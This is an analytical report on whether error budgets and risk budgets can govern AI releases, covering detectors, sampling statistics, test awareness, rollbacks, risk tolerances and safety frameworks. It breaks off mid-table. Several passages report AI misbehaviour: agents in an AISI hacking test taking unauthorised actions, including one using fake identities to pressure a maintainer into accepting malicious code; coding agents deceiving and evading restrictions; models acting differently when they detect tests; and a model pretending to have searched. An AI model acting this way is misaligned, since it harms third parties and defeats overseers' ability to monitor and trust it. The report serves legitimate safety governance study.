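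Outsiders can check such figures only roughly, because conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried to do this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had OpenAI's recent models write new final replies to about 100,000 of them and compared the violations with those in real use. The estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about three. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. An outside auditor could use this method to challenge a company that reported only a tenth of its true rate of harassment, but not to decide whether the company had gone 5% over budget.

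### Unauthorised actions by agents

The available figures for agents are much less precise. According to AiNews, OpenAI monitors tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents at work, and each of the most common kinds of misbehaviour, which include deception and getting around restrictions, affects less than 1% of them. A rate below 1% could still be thousands per million, so we can't tell from this figure whether the agents would meet a budget of ten violations per million tasks.

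The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published an exact count of unauthorised actions by AI agents in a very unusual test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge in July 2026, with seven different models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI hasn't found that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

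Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4.5% to 14.4%. But one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

The average also combines models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, or 3%. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

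It would be a misuse of the 8.2% result to predict that a company whose agents completed a million tasks would have 82,000 with unauthorised actions, because AISI had deliberately removed much of what would normally prevent such actions. It had switched off the developers' classifiers for blocking cyberattacks and given the agents open access to the internet. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task, although agents sometimes misbehaved without this mistake too. AISI points out that the models aren't commercially available in these configurations.

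The test was also a hacking exercise, while most customers give agents more ordinary work, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents misbehave in deployment. It does show that at least two models could do this, which is a good reason to monitor for it.

AISI's two totals also leave open whether a budget should count actions or tasks. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, so a count of actions would depend heavily on how finely somebody divided that effort. A count of tasks is more stable, but an agent that opens one forbidden file would count the same as one that spends days deceiving people. Separate budgets for each level of severity would help here too.

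### Detector errors

A company can't have people read a million task records a month, so it needs an automated detector. Imagine that its agents complete 1,000,000 tasks, its budget is 10 violations, and exactly 10 occur. The detector catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless tasks:

real violations flagged = 10 × 0.8 = 8

false flags = 999,990 / 10,000 ≈ 100

total flags ≈ 108

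The company has only just met its budget, but the detector has flagged nearly eleven times as many tasks as the budget allows. Only about 7% of the flagged tasks are real violations. If the company froze releases based on flags alone, it would do so every month, even if its agents never did anything wrong. Somebody therefore has to review the 108 flagged tasks, a manageable number, and decide which are violations. The count would then depend on human judgement again, and a product team close to the limit would have a reason to dispute every case.

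After the review, the company would count 8 violations. If there had been 12, it would probably have found 9 or 10 and concluded that it was within budget. It could correct for this by dividing the count by 0.8, but only if it knew the detector caught 80% of violations. That rate is hard to measure because the two missed violations are somewhere among 999,892 unflagged tasks, and a person who checked 10,000 of those at random would have about a 2% chance of finding at least one. The company could plant some known violations to see how many the detector caught, though real ones might be harder to spot.

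The detector may also get worse when the company changes the model. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a document about the model's safety tests, OpenAI reports that it now monitors all external use in which the model operates tools. It also reports that the model's "monitorability" is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so misbehaviour is harder to detect by watching the model. Williams and colleagues explain that graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception, and that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. If a new model committed the same 10 violations as the old one, but the detector's catch rate fell from 80% to 40%, the company would find 4 violations instead of 8 and would think the new model was safer.

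Barnes suggests a simpler use for imperfect filters: tracking how often they block something. If the share blocked suddenly goes from 5% to 10%, something has probably changed, and engineers can examine a sample to find out what. This works even if nobody knows the true rate of violations. Such a jump is a good reason to investigate but a poor basis for a freeze, because the users might have changed rather than the model.

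A budget of 10 is also small enough for luck to matter. If violations occur independently, a company that averages 7 a month will go over budget about one month in ten, and one that averages 14 will stay within budget about one month in six. A web service that averages 700 errors against a budget of 1,000 would almost never exceed it. AI developers could reduce this problem by counting violations over a longer period, but a fault would then take longer to show up in the count.

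### The rule of three

For more serious violations, a company would hope to find none at all. It then needs to know how many clean tasks are enough. If each task independently has a probability p of a violation, the chance of completing n tasks without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than p, this chance has to be 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 / p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works in reverse, so n tasks without a violation rule out any rate above about 3 / n.

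| Highest acceptable rate | Tasks needed with no violations |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 10 in a million | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

The five models that behaved well in AISI's test completed only 44 runs between them. By the rule of three, their combined rate could still be nearly 7%, not much below the 8.2% average for all seven. Even 122 clean runs would only have ruled out rates above about 2.5%. A test of this size can't show that a model would meet a budget of 10 violations per million tasks, though it can reveal that a model behaves badly.

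These figures assume a perfect detector. One that catches 80% of violations raises the required sample from 3 / p to 3.75 / p. A company that doesn't know what it is looking for needs a much larger sample. Williams and colleagues used about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4 to try to rule out new kinds of misbehaviour. The rule of three would have let them exclude rates above about 4 per million. But they assumed that their audit might overlook a new kind of misbehaviour until it had occurred ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new kinds, so they could exclude only rates above about 29 per million.

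They also acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of a million. The chance that it will is about 10%. They suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This could greatly reduce the number of conversations they need, but it wouldn't help with a failure that depended on a new ability the model had no chance to use in the earlier conversations.

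### Models that recognise tests

The rule of three also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from tests or real users. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the records in each group of conventional tests, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. It seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

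They also measured how often the model reasoned about how somebody might be overseeing or grading it. It did so in 62% to 76% of samples from tests for scheming and cheating, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. A model that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested will have a lower rate of violations before release than afterwards. Tests could also overstate the rate if a model takes more risks because it believes nothing in the test is real. AISI doesn't yet know to what extent its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

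An error budget avoids much of this problem because it counts what happens in real use, but users suffer the failures first. Williams and colleagues offer a partial solution called deployment simulation. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader then counts the violations. On three measures of test recognition, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

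Deployment simulation resembles what engineers do for web services when they send copies of real requests to a new version before releasing it. If it worked well enough, safety staff could predict how quickly a new model would use up its error budget and object before the release. The results so far are mixed. In 13 comparable cases where the rate of a violation changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12. OpenAI's usual test, made up of prompts that caused trouble in the past, did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that violation rates would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

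Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched. The researchers predicted 17 cases per million replies from GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 352. If the budget had been 100 per million, the model would have easily passed on the forecast, then used more than three times its budget after release. They think the main cause was a technical difference between the simulation and the real service, which they have since addressed. For now, such forecasts seem more useful as a warning than as the basis for deciding whether a company can release a model.

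Agents are harder to simulate because they act on other systems, and an unreleased agent could do real damage during the test, as nearly happened at AISI. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI staff. When the imitating model had access to the original code and past responses, a judging model chose the imitation over the real record 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%. The result is encouraging, although it comes from a single company's programmers and their tools.

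### How long a repair takes

Time to correct a known fault depends on when the clock starts, though it seems like the easiest indicator to measure. AISI stopped its tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the security alert on July 28, but the unauthorised behaviour had begun on July 25. The one-hour response reflects well on the security team, but the roughly three days from the first unauthorised action are a better measure of how long other people were at risk.

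The company also has to decide what counts as a correction. Ferreira describes several ways to repair a model that is already in use, and Barnes adds two more:

| Repair | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block the exact wording of a harmful request | Minutes | A slightly different wording gets through |
| Change the model's standing instructions | Little, as developers can update them at any time | The model may not follow them |
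| Change the rules of a filter | Little, for the same reason | People may find ways around the filter |
| Train the model on one narrow problem | A couple of hours, and a couple more to deploy it | The repair may cause a different problem |
| Give the model a small round of further training | Weeks | The fault remains in the meantime |

A team with a 24-hour target could meet it every time by blocking exact wordings, a method Ferreira considers crude and brittle. The indicator would be more useful if a fault counted as corrected only when the model also passed tests using wordings the repair team hadn't seen.

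### Freezing, restricting or rolling back

These repairs differ from a release freeze, which stops the next release but leaves a faulty model in use. A freeze doesn't remove a faulty version of a web service either, but engineers can usually restore the old version quickly, and the freeze then gives the error count time to recover. A company with a faulty AI model needs to plan what it will do about the version people are using.

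An invented example shows how much this matters. A new model commits 10 violations an hour, while its predecessor committed 2. The company could respond in any of the following ways, and the last column gives the violations over the next 28 days:

| Response | When it takes effect | Violations per hour afterwards | Total in 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze new releases only | Immediately | 10 | 6,720 |
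| Give the model further training | After three weeks | 1 | 5,208 |
| Train it on the narrow problem | After 4 hours | 3 | 2,044 |
| Return to the previous model | After 12 hours | 2 | 1,440 |
| Switch off the affected feature | After 1 hour | 1 | 681 |

A quick partial repair prevents far more harm here than a thorough one that takes three weeks, and the company could do both. Restricting the model works best because it is fast, although customers who rely on the feature would lose it. The freeze achieves nothing by itself during these 28 days, but it could still be worthwhile because it would free engineers to work on the repair and keep another new model from adding faults.

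Thurgood's exception for urgent fixes would be easier to abuse with AI models. A new model usually fixes something, so a product team could justify a launch it already wanted by calling it an urgent fix. The policy would need to limit the exception to changes that do little besides fix the urgent problem.

The argument for a freeze also depends on releases causing most of the problems. Google estimates that they do for its outages, but this is less clear for AI. Williams and colleagues found that violation rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though the largest shifts came with new models. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to a model's instructions while it was in use. But users can also find new ways to misuse an unchanged model, and a freeze wouldn't stop them.

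Rolling back to an older model also brings back that model's faults. If OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2, and people had kept using it the same way, hateful replies would have fallen from 390 to 178 per million, but replies involving violent wrongdoing would have risen from 159 to 249. Someone would have had to decide which was worse. A company that had published its model's weights, the numbers that make it work, couldn't roll back at all, because other people would have copies.

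Teams also need to know that the model caused the problem before they roll it back. Underwood told Google how he tests for this. If a new model performs terribly from the start, the people who launched it should take it back. If a model has worked for weeks and then fails at the same time as five others, the cause is probably in the systems that run them, and the reliability team should fix it. This resembles Thurgood's rule that developers needn't stop feature work when another team caused the outage. Underwood's test works less well for misuse, because one new trick may succeed against several models at once.

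Some companies already plan for actions other than a freeze. Gajjala would have the machine-learning team retrain the model or return to an earlier version when the accuracy budget runs out. Anthropic's job advertisement for a safeguards SRE includes "holding rollback authority when something looks wrong" during the deployment of new classifiers. The engineer could reverse a change without waiting for a monthly count, but this authority appears to cover changes to the safeguards, not the model itself.

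OpenAI has also tried adding restrictions to a model that had misbehaved in internal use. It built a new monitoring system and replayed a small set of situations in which the model had taken misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. This is reasonable evidence that the safeguards worked on known faults, but an error budget would also have to cover the model's next few million tasks, where different faults could appear.

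## Whether the risk of a catastrophe can be set and spent as a budget

An AI developer cannot wait for catastrophes to happen and then count them, so it has to budget using estimates of their risk. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, such as a 1% chance per year that its models will cause a disaster of a given size. It treats this tolerance as a budget and estimates how much of it each model uses. If a new model would push the total estimated risk over the budget, the developer has to improve its safeguards or hold the model back.

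### Spending a risk tolerance

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose such a budget in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, borrowing from aviation and nuclear power. Developers could "spend" risk up to the tolerance and divide it among a model's capabilities. A company that wanted its model to be especially good at programming might allow more of the risk to come from cyberattacks, because the same skills help people break into software. It would then have less of the budget left for, say, biology.

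American regulators once limited the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast in a rocket launch to 30 in a million each, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The regulators later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total hardly changed, but a launch with a debris risk of 80 in a million and almost no other risk would have failed under the old rule and could pass under the new one. An AI developer that pools its risks could likewise use nearly the whole budget on one kind of disaster.

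Unlike an error budget, a risk budget doesn't refill over time. If a model adds 0.3% to the yearly risk, it keeps adding that much every year that people use it. Waiting helps only if the company uses the time to improve its safeguards, withdraw a model or find evidence that the risk is lower than it thought.

Google regards a large unspent error budget as a missed opportunity, but looking for ways to use up an allowance for disasters would be perverse. Many safety regulators avoid this by setting two limits. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In the usual version of this approach, operators between the two limits must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. An AI developer with a tolerance of 1% could adopt a lower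 limit of, say, 0.1%. Between the two, it would have to add every reasonable safeguard even though it had budget left.

### From a yearly risk to a test score

Nobody can measure a model's yearly risk directly, so Campos and colleagues translate the risk tolerance into pairs of indicators that a company can measure. A key risk indicator shows how dangerous a model might be, and a key control indicator shows how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator has to reach a matching one.

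Their fictional example uses Cybench, a set of hacking challenges for AI models. If a model scores 60%, the company must maintain level 3 on a scale of how well it protects the model from theft. The aim is to keep the chance of causing $500M in economic damage below 1% a year. (The published sentence has "below $500M", apparently a slip.) They concede in a footnote that current methods make it hard to link a test score to a risk in this way.

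Some invented figures show how the link would work. Suppose theft is the only danger, and experts think that anyone who stole the model would have a 20% chance of causing that much damage within a year:

yearly risk = chance of theft × chance that the thieves cause the damage

highest acceptable chance of theft = 1% / 20% = 5%

If level 3 security keeps the yearly chance of theft below 5%, the company is within its tolerance. For a more capable model that gave thieves a 50% chance of success, the yearly chance of theft would have to stay below 2%. Once the company has set its tolerance and knows how capable the model is, it can work out the security it needs. Campos and colleagues point out that few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so developers may have to limit the model's capabilities instead.

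The 20% would come from a survey of experts. Campos and colleagues suggest the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The experts might judge which hacking tasks a model would have to master to raise criminals' chances of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. A test made up of those tasks would measure real danger better than an ordinary benchmark.

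A realistic calculation would need to include more than one route to the damage. Criminals might also misuse the model as paying customers. If that added 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk, theft could add only 0.6, and the highest acceptable chance of theft would fall from 5% to 3%. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks for these calculations. These are diagrams of linked events in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it, and analysts can update the whole network when they learn something new. But the estimate leaves out any route that nobody has thought of, however dangerous it is.

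If a company can't reach the required level of protection, Campos and colleagues think it should stop development until it can. They want the company to do most of the estimating before the final training run, partly because commercial pressure is lower then than just before a release. As with an error budget, the safety team would then only have to show that the model scored 60% and that security is below level 3.

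### How much an estimate should decide

Koessler and colleagues would give the estimates less weight. They agree that a limit on risk is the ideal basis for a decision, because it deals directly with the harm people care about. But there have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

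They therefore recommend that companies use risk estimates mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely on those thresholds when deciding on a release. An estimate above the limit could still have consequences, such as further tests or a report to the board or a regulator, who might be able to veto the release. They expect estimates to deserve more weight as the methods improve.

In both proposals, estimates affect a release mostly through thresholds chosen earlier. The proposals differ mainly in how strictly the company has to follow those thresholds. Under the approach of Koessler and colleagues, a company could keep a capability threshold that looked too lax by its own estimates if it had good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capability was very beneficial. This flexibility is sensible when the estimates are poor, but it also gives a product team two respectable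 arguments for going ahead, so safety staff would be back to arguing about each release.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, go much further in the other direction and let a program act on the estimates automatically. The program watches an AI system in use and can see only what goes into it and what it does. From this it estimates how much risk comes from the system's training data, its hardware and the model itself, each of which has its own budget:

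total budget = data budget + hardware budget + model budget

When the estimated risk from one part is too high, the program restricts the system, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky decisions. The program doesn't decide whether a company may release a model, and it could intervene only when harm develops slowly enough.

Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm, the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a certain loss of $5M equals a 1% chance of losing $500M. A company could meet such a budget while running a small risk of enormous harm, much as the pacemaker in the earlier example could meet its target and still stop for five minutes. The Cybench example avoids this problem by specifying both the size of the loss and its probability.

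They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the program will keep all three risks within budget with a chosen probability. Suppose a company accepts a 5% chance that at least one risk goes over budget at some point during a year of daily checks. If it divides this equally among the three budgets and 365 days, each gets:

0.05 / (3 × 365) ≈ 0.0046%

Every day, the program has to keep its estimate of the chance of exceeding each budget below this figure, with a margin for errors in the estimate. If the estimates could be too low by more than 0.0046 percentage points, that margin wouldn't fit and the guarantee wouldn't apply. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that somebody has to establish this accuracy for each system. It is hard to see how anyone could establish it for a catastrophe that has never happened.

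### A release close to the limit

Imagine a company with a tolerance of 1% a year, of which its existing models use 0.6%. Its analysts estimate that a new model would add 0.3%, but they think the true figure could be anywhere from 0.05% to 1.5%. Whether the model passes depends on which number the company uses:

| Figure used | Risk added | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 0.05% | 0.65% | Passes |
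| Central estimate | 0.3% | 0.9% | Passes |
| Average, if each end has a 1 in 10 chance of being right | 0.395% | 0.995% | Just passes |
| Average, if each end has a 1 in 4 chance of being right | 0.54% | 1.14% | Fails |
| High end of the range | 1.5% | 2.1% | Fails |

The product team will prefer the central estimate and the safety team the high end, and neither would be misreporting the analysis. The averages are the best candidates for the actual chance of a disaster because they weight each possibility by how likely it is. They are above the central estimate because the high end is much further from it than the low end is. But the averages still depend on how likely the analysts think the extremes are, and reasonable people could easily disagree about whether that chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in 4.

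Whoever picks the estimate therefore decides on the release, unless the policy already specifies which figure to use. Koessler and colleagues say the choice depends on how a company weighs the harm of allowing a dangerous release against the downside of blocking a safe one. If the harm would be irreversible, there is a good case for using the high end of the range. This would also give the product team a reason to pay for research, because evidence that narrowed the range to between 0.2% and 0.35% would allow the release. But it would also give the company a reason to report a narrower range than the evidence supports.

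The 0.6% for the existing models is also an estimate. If its high end were 1.2%, the company might be over its tolerance before it released anything new.

Koessler and colleagues worry that a strict limit will encourage companies to produce low estimates. One remedy they suggest is to break a scenario into steps and give each to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one person might judge how much a model helps attackers to think of a plan, another how much it helps them obtain the material, and others how much it helps them to multiply, prepare and release it. This makes it harder for any one person to steer the result, but it doesn't help much if all the assessors are too optimistic. If five assessors each put the probability of their step 20% too low, the combined estimate will be 0.8⁵, or about a third, of what it should be, so a risk of 0.9% would be estimated at about 0.3%.

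### Checking the estimates

Banks have a similar reason to underestimate their risks, because a bank whose trading model predicts small losses can hold less capital. Under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank supervision, the model has to predict a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. If actual losses exceed the prediction on no more than four of the last 250 trading days, the model is in the green zone. Five to nine such days put it in the yellow zone, where the bank may have to hold more capital, and ten or more put it in the red zone.

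With an accurate model, losses will exceed the prediction on an average of 2.5 days a year. If those days are independent, the model will stay in the green zone about 89% of the time. If losses exceed the prediction three times as often as they should, the model will leave the green zone about 87% of the time. Supervisors can therefore usually detect a threefold error within a year, without understanding how the bank calculated its figures.

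An error budget wouldn't work for a company that claimed a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe when the true risk was 3%. The company would have a 74% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 90% if its claim were correct. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk was no higher than 1%, and the models would be very different long before then. A catastrophe would be good evidence that the estimate was too low, but that evidence would come too late to prevent the harm.

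*Quantified Risk Budgeting*, an online proposal to combine methods from finance, nuclear safety and economics, calls verification the weakest link in AI safety. It also acknowledges that finance's way of dividing up risk failed badly in 2008. One problem with the Basel test is that you can learn little from 250 ordinary days about how a model will perform in a crisis. Even banks, which have a result to check every day, can't easily test their estimates of the worst losses.

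An AI developer could at least check parts of its estimate. In the theft example, it could hire people to try to steal the model. If 60 independent attempts all failed, the rule of three would support the claim that a single attempt has no more than a 5% chance of success, though real thieves might be more skilled or try more often. The developer could also count how often users get around the safeguards each month, a measure that Campos and colleagues suggest. But it couldn't safely test whether thieves would have a 20% chance of causing $500M in damage. The final figure would combine the developer's measurements with experts' guesses, and would be only as reliable as the guesses.

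### What developers have committed to

Few developers have said how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. On setting a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other nine scored below 10%. None of the 12 expressed its tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity.

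OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. For deliberate misuse, xAI sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But neither company says what probability of such an event it would accept, so there is no total to budget against.

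Stelling and colleagues work or used to work at SaferAI, which also produced the framework by Campos and colleagues that they use as their standard. They therefore mark companies down for lacking what their own organisation recommends. They also assess only what companies have written, and a company may be more careful in practice than its documents suggest. But readers can check whether a framework contains a probability without accepting this scoring system, and others who looked have found none. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five frameworks and found that none stated an acceptable level of remaining risk. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, though the paper gives only their own views, and they believe that creating superhuman AI now would most likely end in disaster.

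Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any of the 12 on every criterion. It would score 75% on risk governance, which covers matters such as audits and board oversight, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. This suggests that nobody yet has a good method to copy for that work, so the low scores aren't only a matter of reluctance.

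Companies revise these documents, so the scores describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Collman and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which dropped a promise to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause.

The law doesn't require a risk budget either. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice for general-purpose AI. They then have to give the EU's AI Office a framework that defines measurable tiers for each serious risk, based on what a model can do, and they may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. They may add risk estimates to these tiers, but they can satisfy the code with capability thresholds alone if they can justify them.

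California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1M each time a company violates its own. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. It could be easier to show that a company broke a promise to keep a risk below 1% a year than a promise to avoid "severe" risks. Fining companies for breaking their own rules may therefore encourage them to write vague ones.

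### Who should set the tolerance

Google can let a product's owner choose the reliability target by weighing, for example, a $900 gain in revenue against the cost of an improvement, because a wrong choice hurts the owner's own product. An AI developer that made the same calculation for a catastrophe would leave out most of the damage, which would fall on people outside the company.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion is considering a release that would earn it $100 million but add 0.3% to the risk of a disaster costing $500 billion. The expected damage is 0.3% of $500 billion, or $1.5 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most 0.3% of $10 billion, or $30 million. It would still expect to profit from the release, even if everyone else would be much better off without it. The benefits to customers might justify the risk, but the company isn't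 a neutral judge of that.

Campos et al. and Koessler et al. both conclude that regulators should ultimately set the risk tolerance. The American aviation regulator decided that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. When American nuclear regulators set their safety goals, they consulted the public and compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor.

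It is less clear what number an AI regulator should choose. Many regulators have copied another industry's threshold, but thresholds differ enormously between industries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable yearly probabilities ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The 1% in the Cybench example is 10,000 times higher than the most permissive of these, although it concerns money, not deaths, and Campos and colleagues meant it only as an illustration. A regulator could instead weigh costs against benefits, as the shipping industry has tried to do by using company revenue as a measure of benefit. This would be difficult for AI, because revenue doesn't reflect the full value of benefits such as scientific discoveries.

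A regulator would also have to divide the tolerated risk among companies. If five developers each had a budget of 1% a year and their risks were independent, the public would face a risk of about 4.9% a year, or nearly 40% over ten years. No company could see this combined risk from its own budget, and a company that joined the market later would want a share too.

Companies can also keep risk out of their budgets by measuring it against what competitors offer. Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, either of which would add 0.4% to the yearly risk. If each assumes that the other will go ahead, each can claim that its own release makes almost no difference. Both release their models, and neither budget includes the extra 0.4%. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could become reckless this way because they expect their competitors to be. Stelling and colleagues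 found that several frameworks already measure risk relative to other companies.

Other people object to setting any tolerance at all. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes an emerging approach that draws on the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable instead of trying to manage them. A government could ban particular uses of AI completely, but a limit of zero on the chance of a catastrophe would stop every release, just as a reliability target of 100% would. Bans also need clear boundaries, and the paper notes that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which companies use for help with biological weapons, aren't precise enough to enforce consistently.

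Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want developers to consult the public and publish their own risk tolerance. Developers already accept some risk whenever they release a model, and publishing a tolerance would at least let other people see how much.

### Whether to put a number on a guess

Many people distrust numerical estimates of catastrophic risk because they look more precise than they are. A risk estimate of 0.3% looks like a measured error rate of 0.3%, but it may be little more than several experts' guesses multiplied together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points to a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI systems and lists setting risk criteria among the unsolved problems. A number could even make matters worse if it gave an executive a scientific-looking reason to approve a release.

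Collman and colleagues reply that a company should put a number on its uncertainty, even if the number is a guess, and revise it as it learns more. If the company understands the danger poorly, its estimate should have a wide range. They add that NASA often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the risk levels at which it would halt. A company that refuses to give a number still has to decide whether to release its model, and outsiders then can't tell whether it thinks the risk is 0.01% or 10%.

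This argument is convincing as a case for publishing estimates, but less so as a case for letting them stop a release automatically. If a company publishes a range of 0.05% to 1.5%, outsiders can see how little it knows and challenge its reasoning. But to use that range to decide whether a release goes ahead, someone must choose a figure from it, and the objection about precision applies again.

Collman and colleagues also want companies to estimate the risk from dangers they haven't identified. They criticise Anthropic for leaving highly persuasive AI out of its commitments, which Anthropic explained by saying it didn't yet understand the subject well enough. They argue that a company could justify such an omission by showing that the risk was below some stated level, but not by citing a lack of understanding.

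In a risk budget, leaving out a danger has the same effect as estimating it at zero. A safety team that discovers a new danger makes the company's position look worse, even though the danger was there all along, so managers have a reason not to look for more. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies at 10% or less on their plans to find new kinds of risk.

A company could reduce this problem by keeping part of the budget in reserve. If it set aside 0.3 percentage points of its 1% budget for unknown dangers, a newly discovered risk of 0.1% would come out of the reserve and wouldn't immediately block a release. The company would have to guess how large the reserve should be, but its guess would surely be better than zero. In the invented case above, the reserve would have left only 0.1% for the new model, whose risk would then have exceeded the budget even on the central estimate.

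Collman and colleagues suspect that honest risk estimates would look so bad that developers have a strong incentive not to make them. If they are right, a company required to stay within a risk budget could respond with dishonest estimates. Koessler and colleagues accept that regulators may have to make their own risk estimates, which would require detailed information from the companies and considerable expertise.

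## Whether AI safety staff could enforce a freeze

Even an honest budget for AI risk needs somebody who can stop a model when the budget runs out. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the testing organisation METR, explains that frontier safety frameworks commonly set conditions for halting development. But senior management usually decides whether a model has met those conditions, and safety staff only advise.

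### Who advises and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides release decisions among three bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. A board committee oversees the leadership's decisions. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that this committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns.

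The advisory group can't hold up a release by withholding its opinion, because OpenAI's rules let the leadership decide without it. Under the company's first framework, the chief executive also appointed the group's members to one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*.

Under Thurgood's policy, releases stay frozen unless someone acts. A release at OpenAI also has to wait for a decision, but the safety advisers don't make that decision, and no count or score determines it.

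OpenAI does set some numbers beforehand. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores which suggest that a model may have become dangerously capable. The advisory group considers these scores along with other evidence and reaches its finding by "holistic judgment". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, also relies on judgement. It records that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, a precaution that helps safety staff.

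The *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of danger, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model at the "High" level. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

The most quantitative trigger concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model is Critical if, for several months, it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for instance in four weeks. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made about three generations' worth of progress before the trigger applied. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier sign, an AI agent that is better at research than any human scientist, but gives no number for that sign.

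Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company created to choose some of its directors, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust also approves the reviewers. Outside reviews should give the Trust better information, although a bad review wouldn't stop a training run by itself.

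Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, internal councils approve the company's response when a model comes close to a dangerous level of capability. The framework doesn't use an error budget, although Google invented the concept.

### What stopped in 2026

AI developers halted or delayed work several times in 2026, so we can check whether a rule made them do it.

| What stopped | What set it off | Did a rule set in advance require it? | How long it lasted |
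|---|---|---|---|
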